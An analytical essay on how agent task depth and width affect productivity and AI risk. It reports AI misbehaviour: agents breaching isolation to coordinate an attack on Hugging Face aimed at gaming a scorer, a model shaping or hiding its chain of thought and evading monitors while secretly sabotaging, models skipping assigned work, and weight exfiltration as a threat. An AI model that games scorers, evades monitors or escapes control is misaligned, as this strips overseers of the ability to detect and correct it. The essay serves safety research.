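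The compiler still relies on GCC for a small piece of 16-bit code needed to start Linux on some processors. That code must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's own version took more than 60, and Opus could not shrink it. This gap had little to do with how Carlini divided the work, and more agents would probably not have helped, because the problem was a single piece of work beyond the model's ability.

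Carlini did not run the project with a single agent, so there is no measured speed-up. He also built the tests, the claims system and the comparison with GCC himself, so the agents did not find these ways of dividing the work on their own.

### Several whole attempts at the same task

Agents can also work in parallel without dividing the task, if each attempts all of it. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, calls parallelism competitive when one success is enough, as when two agents try different repairs for the same bug. Wei calls it constructive when every branch has to finish, as when two agents read two files that a repair depends on.

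Competitive parallelism, in which several agents attempt the same task, mainly improves reliability. If each attempt succeeds half the time, failures are independent and a test can recognise a success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. Each attempt still has to complete the whole chain of dependent steps, so the task's span stays the same.

Running several attempts at the same task in parallel can still shorten the wait, because some attempts happen to take a shorter route. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran three teams of agents, all using GPT-4o, on each of 165 questions from GAIA. In one version, the system took the first answer and stopped the other teams, which was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as a single team, with about the same accuracy, and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. In the other version,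 a model read all three answers and the reasoning behind them before choosing a final answer. This version solved about nine more questions in total at roughly three times the cost, and was usually slower than a single team because it had to wait for the slowest of the three.

Suppose an attempt is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 15 minutes. A single attempt takes 10 minutes on average, and the fastest of three takes about 6.7. More attempts would bring the average closer to 5 minutes but never below it. Zhang and colleagues' speed-ups therefore come from avoiding detours, and going from three teams to five helped only a little. Telling the teams to follow different plans worked no better than letting them plan independently.

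Repeated attempts help little when failures are not independent. On the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always fails, a hundred attempts are no better than one. Repeated attempts also require a way to select the right answer. Kim and colleagues tested teams of independent agents in a system that combined their outputs without comparing them. These teams succeeded 37.0% of the time across all six benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for single agents.

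When a task can be divided into steps that are easy to check, retrying individual steps is much more effective than retrying the whole task. If a task has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, one attempt at the whole task succeeds 35% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 72% of the time. If an agent instead checks each step and tries it up to three times, it completes the task 99% of the time and needs about 11 step attempts on average. The voting system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi also repeated single steps rather than whole attempts.

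## Joining finished pieces into projects and jobs

Integration work is making separately finished pieces work together. Even a team that has divided a program well has to do it. For example, the checkout page that one agent wrote has to accept the prices, dates and customer records that other agents' code produces.

Much of this work has to wait until the pieces exist. It is also hard to divide, since whoever does it needs to know something about every piece, and forty modules have 780 pairs that could clash (40 × 39 / 2). Integration also tends to expose faults that require rework. For example, integrating the sixty-hour program with a span of 21 hours might reveal three faults one after another, each needing an hour of repair and two hours of repeated joining and testing. The work would then grow from 60 hours to 69 and the span from 21 to 30, so the greatest possible speed-up would fall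 from 2.9 to 2.3. Developers can limit this rework by joining pieces early and often, while little depends on them, but this means more rounds of joining.

### Tasks that come in bundles

Many tasks that look separate are hard to take out of the job around them. When the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why they had not automated email, since most emails take far less than an hour to write. Epoch's researcher went through some of his own:

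| Email | What an AI would lack |
|---|---|
| About a possible job | Whether he wants the job, and his schedule |
| Following up a conversation about a project | What they said in the conversation |
| Asking for feedback on some work | Expertise in the topic |
| Asking for advice about Epoch's kind of research | Knowledge of how Epoch works on the inside |

Some of these gaps are easy to close, for example by giving the AI access to a calendar. Others might require recording office conversations, which raises privacy and security problems.

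These emails don't depend on one another. He could answer them in any order, and someone who knew everything he knows could write all four at once. They are difficult because each draws on carried state, the months of things he has seen and heard. Epoch therefore rejects the idea that an AI able to do every one-second task could do every job. Cutting work that finely makes each piece depend on context from the others and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure.

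Benchmark designers face the same problem when they cut tasks out of real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that bug reports and code changes in public software projects come from long exchanges between people, so the description, code and tests do not always make a clean, isolated task. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals at work may change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

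Epoch has since tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test of six models on 11 tasks and conclude that AI can't do these jobs yet. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%. They met about two thirds of the grading criteria, which doesn't mean they finished two thirds of the tasks. How useful such work is depends on how long a person needs to finish it.

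### Code that works but does not fit

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 estimates that time for software. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. The jobs had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its runs.

METR staff then read 15 of the agent's patches (proposed changes to the code) and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main functionality that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the jobs originally took. The average for all 15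 was 42 minutes.

Most of the faults in the four patches concerned how they fitted into the project, not what they did. These faults hardly depend on one another. Someone can write the documentation before or after correcting the formatting, and METR says a simple reminder might fix each fault. The study is therefore evidence that integration takes time, but not that it requires a long chain of dependent steps. It is also small, and METR's staff estimated the repair times instead of asking the maintainers. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than many smaller projects need. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that tidy code and documentation matter less when AIs do the engineering, since both become more useful as a project grows.

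In METR's March 2026 study, maintainers rejected many AI-written SWE-bench patches that had passed the automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to this rate, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' scores on this measure were on average 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

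The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included untidy code, broken code elsewhere in the program, and failure to fix the problem. Some human-written patches were rejected too, which shows that acceptance also depends on who is reviewing.

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human repairs also changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results provide little evidence about joining large pieces. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended dropping this set of tasks because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that some of the problems had probably appeared in the models' training data. Contamination might raise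 the test scores, but it is unlikely to explain why maintainers rejected so many passing patches, since a model that had memorized the original repair would tend to write something the project had already accepted.

### Whole projects from freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

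When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These were still the three highest scores on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in late July. Part of the rise may come from a better set-up. Earlier agents could spend up to $30 per project, but Fable 5 could spend $150, and the newer agents had up to 24 hours and could use more than 30 professional applications.

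When the index launched, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' results, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some results had more than one of these faults. A typical inconsistency was a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. The agents mostly failed because individual pieces were bad or absent, so their low scores are weak evidence about how well they join pieces together. The index also leaves out projects that involve a team or conversations with the client, which would require more joining.

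A newer result shows how a bad join can escape notice. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Each file might have passed on its own as rough work, but the picture did not show the model.

Spotting this requires opening the 3D file and comparing it with the picture. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to make such checks and tuned it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

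Success on the index stays flat or rises slightly as human completion time increases. This doesn't rule out the idea that bigger projects fail because they need more joining, since the projects also differ greatly in kind. Transcribing music is quick for a professional but still beyond the models, while some digital art takes a person hours and a model minutes.

### The weakest step in a chain

Economists commonly explain in two ways why progress on single tasks may not carry over to a whole job. One treats a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker is left with a different mix that may demand more or less expertise. The other treats production as a chain whose weakest step limits the output. A team that can review 20 code changes a week will still finish only 20 if its programmers start writing 100 instead of 50. Michael Kremer's 1993 version is called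 the O-ring theory, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested the second idea on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They tracked developers' work through six stages. Developers write lines of code, which make up files. They record related changes as a commit, and combine commits into a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the main program. Pull requests build up a project, which developers may publish as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

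The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer with similar activity in the same week a year earlier. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code during typing; agents that a developer supervises in real time; and autonomous agents that work alone and return a result. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
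|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Adding the columns gives the study's main result, an increase of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use a formula for how an increase at one stage carries over to the next:

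G(next) = [θ · G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

G is the factor by which output grows at one stage. θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on that output, and σ measures how easily more of it can replace human effort there. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. A σ well below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and assemble it.

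Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54, or 54% more files, compared with the observed 51%. Applying the formula four more times gives 9% more releases, compared with the observed 10%. Even with unlimited code, which would reduce the first term to zero, the formula predicts only 59% more files and between 9% and 10% more releases. In this model, tripling the amount of code therefore produces nearly all the extra releases possible from faster code-writing alone.

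The model is very simple. It uses the same θ and σ at every stage and assumes that developers do not spend the time they save on reviewing and releasing. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and do not claim to have found the true values.

### An illustration with Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives another way to read the result. If coding became 2.8 times as fast, nothing else changed and releases rose by a factor of 1.3, then the share c of the path to a release that consists of coding would satisfy

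1 / (1 − c + c/2.8) = 1.3

which gives c ≈ 36%. On this reading, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%.

This is only an illustration. Amdahl's law concerns the time one fixed job takes, whereas Demirer and colleagues counted commits and releases and did not time jobs. Their 180% rise in commits includes the effect of autonomous agents, but their 30% rise in releases does not, because these agents cannot issue releases and the researchers could not isolate their effect. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140%, which would make coding about 40% of the path. Counting lines instead of commits would make it about 24%, since lines rose more than sixteenfold. The law also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but more code gives people more to review.

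Extra work may not show up in release counts, because a developer who releases a new version every month may put more into each one. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but by about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. People who adopt a tool may also be starting a busy period anyway. To check for this, the researchers looked at people who adopted GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found no lasting rise in commits. Commits rose by 23% after people adopted Docker, a software tool that may itself make developers more productive, but this was far below the rise for supervised agents.

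More releases do not guarantee more use either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more attention to give, and neither would be a problem of joining code.

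### Reorganising the work or automating the joins

The bottleneck may be temporary if people can change the way they work. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), reports Demirer's view that the results reflect workflows from before AI. Demirer suggests using smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving people to later stages such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Epoch says that automating a task in the past often meant reorganising the work around it. Carlini also reorganised work for agents when he brought in an existing compiler for comparison.

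AI may also take over some of the joining. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, which fits the fact that they assemble pull requests themselves instead of only supplying code for people to assemble. The formula also implies that the same improvement affects releases more at a later stage, because fewer human steps remain to reduce its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages.

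How far this can go depends on review. In their model, the useful output of an AI at a given stage is

min(a, φ · h)

where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the hours people spend reviewing it, and φ is the amount they can review per hour. If agents produce 100 changes and people have ten hours to review three an hour, only 30 changes count. Better code raises φ, because reviewers can approve it faster. If nobody needs to check the output at all, the limit disappears.

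In the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety paired each working agent with a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the money ran out. This improved the results, but the automated judge's errors show that an AI reviewer can still pass work that a client would refuse.

Software with good tests is easier to join, because the tests can automatically check much of how the pieces fit together each time an agent adds one. When Carlini's agents built on their own earlier work, new features kept breaking old ones, and he had to add stricter automatic checks on every change. Those checks caught new code that broke something the tests covered, but they could not detect whether the compiler's parts duplicated one another or whether its design would still make sense at twice the size.

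## Which kind of length matters for risk

Agents are still better at producing pieces than at fitting them together, and this weakness might limit the harm they can do. It would do so if the most dangerous projects an AI could carry out on its own contain long irreducible chains of steps, if agents fail on such chains before they fail on other work, and if nobody else does the chained part for them. In that case, an agent that can't complete deep tasks can't cause the worst harms, however much shallow work it does.

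### Does low depth protect?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give some support for the idea that dangerous projects are deep. They write that the more severe risks typically require advanced capabilities, and give as examples a sophisticated cyberattack and an AI secretly copying its own weights (the numbers set by training) out of its developer's control. They expect an AI capable of these things to rely on sophisticated planning and reasoning.

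But some harmful work is wide. A thousand agents looking for security flaws can each examine a different program, and a flaw that one finds is useful to an attacker even if the other 999 find nothing. The search does not take a chain of steps, although using the flaw may.

The experiments on longer chains do not clearly show that agents fail on chains first. Models did worse than their single-step success predicted on Motwani and colleagues' maths problems, but better in Wan and colleagues' business software. The idea that agents fail on chains first also looks doubtful for the strongest models in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cyber capability. It reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems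 "without a person guiding each step". This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, but it obliged the company to add safeguards even for internal use.

Width can also make up for unreliability on a chain, because an attacker can try many times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step network attack. The table shows what different per-step success rates would imply for a chain of that length, assuming that one failed step ends an attempt and that attempts are independent.

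| Success on each step | One attempt finishes | At least one of 20 attempts finishes | At least one of 1,000 finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 50% | over 99% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 2% | 55% |

A low completion rate on a single attempt may therefore give little protection. On a real network, failed attempts could alert the defenders, and attempts by copies of one model tend to fail at the same place, so the right-hand columns overstate the attacker's chance of success. The designers also decided what counts as a step. Some steps may not depend on each other, and others may take an agent many turns.

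The premise that nobody else does the chained part is false if a skilled person is involved. An intruder who understands networks can plan the attack, give separate pieces to agents and combine the results, much as developers now assemble code that agents write. The intruder's time to combine results still limits the scale of the attack. Low depth therefore protects better against an AI acting alone or directed by an unskilled user than against one directed by an expert.

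### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents combined one another's work. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a Redwood Research staff member learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

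Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they shared the aim of getting a passing score from the automatic scorer anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents worked in parallel and in sequence. More than 50 were taking part within hours of the first message. About ten hours in, the agent that had started the board gave a new agent a dossier of the research so far. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, which METR estimates was about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. Of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the new agent.

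METR reports that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents didn't need an outside expert to connect the pieces, and newcomers could take over because the state of the work was written down.

The incident is weaker evidence that shallow agents can do serious harm by sheer numbers. One of the models was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and individual runs were extremely long, so many of the agents may have been able to follow long chains themselves. The figure of 700 also doesn't show how far the work divided, and the coordinating agent noted "too many duplicate efforts". About five days passed between the first message and the end of the period METR studied, which sets a loose limit on the span, since the longest chain of dependent steps on the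 board in that period can't have taken longer. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

### Reasoning that has to pass through text

Depth might also help people catch harmful behaviour. A transformer can do only a limited chain of calculation in one forward pass, so Korbak and colleagues argue that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to go through the written chain of thought, which the model uses as working memory. If the worst harms require such long reasoning, people can understand the text, and the harmful part of the reasoning appears in it, then an automated monitor that reads the text can flag suspicious reasoning in time for the company to block an action, replace it with a safer one or investigate.

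Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud (necessity) and its tendency to do so (propensity). A model that writes "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test may not have needed to write anything. Monitors can catch such cases, but a model with a reason to hide its thinking could leave out the remark, though not reasoning that it needs to complete the task. They say it is unclear how much of the past success of monitoring came from each.

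Each premise has a weak point. Memory that people can't read would remove the limit on how much an agent can calculate without writing it down, and Sheffield and colleagues add that a group of agents communicating in a form people can't read would have the same effect.

OpenAI may already have taken a small step in this direction. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that part of Astra's network is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring. He and colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking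 it further.

Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, because Sheffield and colleagues think those may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. An increase that large would equal years of depth growth in standard designs, though latent reasoning would add far more.

The premise that the worst harms need long reasoning is also uncertain. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but call it an open question in general. As companies give AI systems more high-stakes work, a single simple action may be enough to cause such harm. For example, an agent that manages a hospital's records could delete them with one command.

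How much reasoning counts as "long" also changes as models improve. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe using only single forward passes. Developers would therefore have to test for dangerous abilities with the chain of thought switched off.

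Finally, the text may become hard to read or stop reflecting the reasoning. Models learn to write like people because they first train on human text. Korbak and colleagues warn that long reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, could make the written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Training a model to produce shorter or more acceptable reasoning could also make the text a less faithful record. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an automatic grader to track legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters).

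### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that chain-of-thought monitorability is substantially lower for Astra than for earlier models. In the tests, Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer. The second model sees only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything.

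When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes none, and the gap narrowed when the two models wrote similar, longer amounts. In two test settings the gap remained even then. Astra's answers there shifted because of something the testers had changed, but it gave a plausible justification in its reasoning that was unrelated to the change.

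Astra is also much better at shaping its chain of thought on request. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, testers asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought, then answered correctly.

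That question needs a single remembered fact, so there was no reasoning to hide. In another example, Astra had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It complied, but its calculation was still visible in the oddly capitalised text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought.

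This is the best reply to the objection from Astra, because the argument from necessity still holds for tasks that need long reasoning. But fewer tasks now need it. With reasoning switched off, Astra can do far more than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room for working elsewhere. AISI's tests suggest that the time horizon without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a setting without reasoning, but Astra sometimes writes almost no reasoning anyway.

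A long project may contain no single decision that requires written reasoning. Results still have to pass between steps as commands, files and notes, which a monitor can read, but each piece may look like ordinary work. OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only actions to catch most highly destructive ones, but such a monitor would struggle to distinguish deliberate underperformance in safety research from an honest mistake. For monitoring, the number of steps therefore matters less than how much thought the hardest decision takes.

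Giving the model a plan can further shorten its chain of thought. OpenAI asked Astra to do a coding task while secretly carrying out sabotage, with or without step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that saw only the chain of thought, especially with instructions and at low reasoning effort. A specialised monitor that saw the whole run and flagged anything doubtful caught nearly every case. So a person who supplies the joining steps may also remove some of the text that would have exposed the model.

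There is no agreement about the cause. OpenAI is "quite confident" that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, while Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly to the fall in monitorability. Both claims could be true, because controlling the reasoning text is different from tending to write less of it.

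OpenAI stresses that most of the evasion happened when testers asked for it, and that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate of rule-breaking offers only limited reassurance. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, and does not regard low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

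### Systems that can only do divided work

The commenter who proposed the decomposed time horizon in April 2026 argued that if AIs finish huge projects mainly because those projects are easy to hand over, they are probably weaker at learning on the job and do well mostly on work similar to their training. In that case, people would stay closely involved until later in the automation of AI research, and alignment would probably be less of a concern early on.

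The commenter didn't spell out the last step, which is presumably that an AI with a harmful aim of its own would have to pursue it through many handoffs between workers, leaving notes that people could read, while people checked the work at the handoffs. This assumes at least four things.

- *Harmful projects are as hard to divide as the work the AI fails at.* The commenter's own example of easily divided work includes the search for security flaws. The argument is therefore about AIs pursuing their own aims, and gives little comfort about people who misuse them.
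- *An aim is lost when one worker replaces another.* This is plausible for a relay of people, but copies of one model have the same tendencies, so nobody has to pass the aim on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had separate tasks and came to the same aim because they faced the same obstacle.
- *People remain at the joins.* Companies have a strong incentive to automate this work, and it will be easier to automate if AIs become better than people at working in relay, as Greenblatt thinks they may.
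- *The early period lasts long enough to be useful.* If a relay of one-week AI workers could speed up AI research as much as Greenblatt suggested, systems that need divided work could help to build ones that do not, and the safer period could be short.

The commenter accepted that AIs with short horizons, perhaps even current models, could have large effects. Greenblatt described milder misalignment in his own divided projects, where models skipped large parts of a task or stopped before the work was done. He said this seriously reduced productivity. These failures are not catastrophic, but they show that dividing work does not by itself produce agents that do what their users want. The argument is most convincing for the danger of a single AI carrying out a secret plan over months.

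### Reporting depth and width separately

An evaluator who treated depth and width as separate sources of risk would need several figures for each model, preferably for each dangerous field.

| Figure | What it would show | Nearest existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of dependent steps the model finishes, at 50% and 90% reliability | Whether it could carry out a staged operation alone | Interaction depth, for terminal tasks |
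| Longest task it finishes without written reasoning | How much it could do before a monitor had reasoning to read | The time horizon without a chain of thought |
| Gain from adding more agents, on a fixed task | How far someone could scale up wide work | Speed-up and critical steps |
| Success when a person supplies the plan | How little protection low depth gives against experts | Tests with and without step-by-step instructions |

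OpenAI's description of its Critical level combines width and depth. Exploiting flaws across many systems is a matter of width, and doing so without guidance at each step is largely a matter of depth. It's unclear from this description how OpenAI would classify a model that could search thousands of programs for flaws but needed a person to plan every attack.

Proposals for better reporting mostly concern depth and readability. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, use them in training and release decisions, and document any choice of a design whose reasoning people can't read. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and making it a key metric in training and release decisions. OpenAI's system card for Astra partly meets these recommendations. The company says it won't accept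 a further fall in monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It plans to explain its approach in the coming months.

These measures would miss much of the risk from width. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and report NLS depth. Exchanging messages in ordinary text does not raise NLS depth, so the 1,200 agents on the message board would get the same score as one of them working alone.
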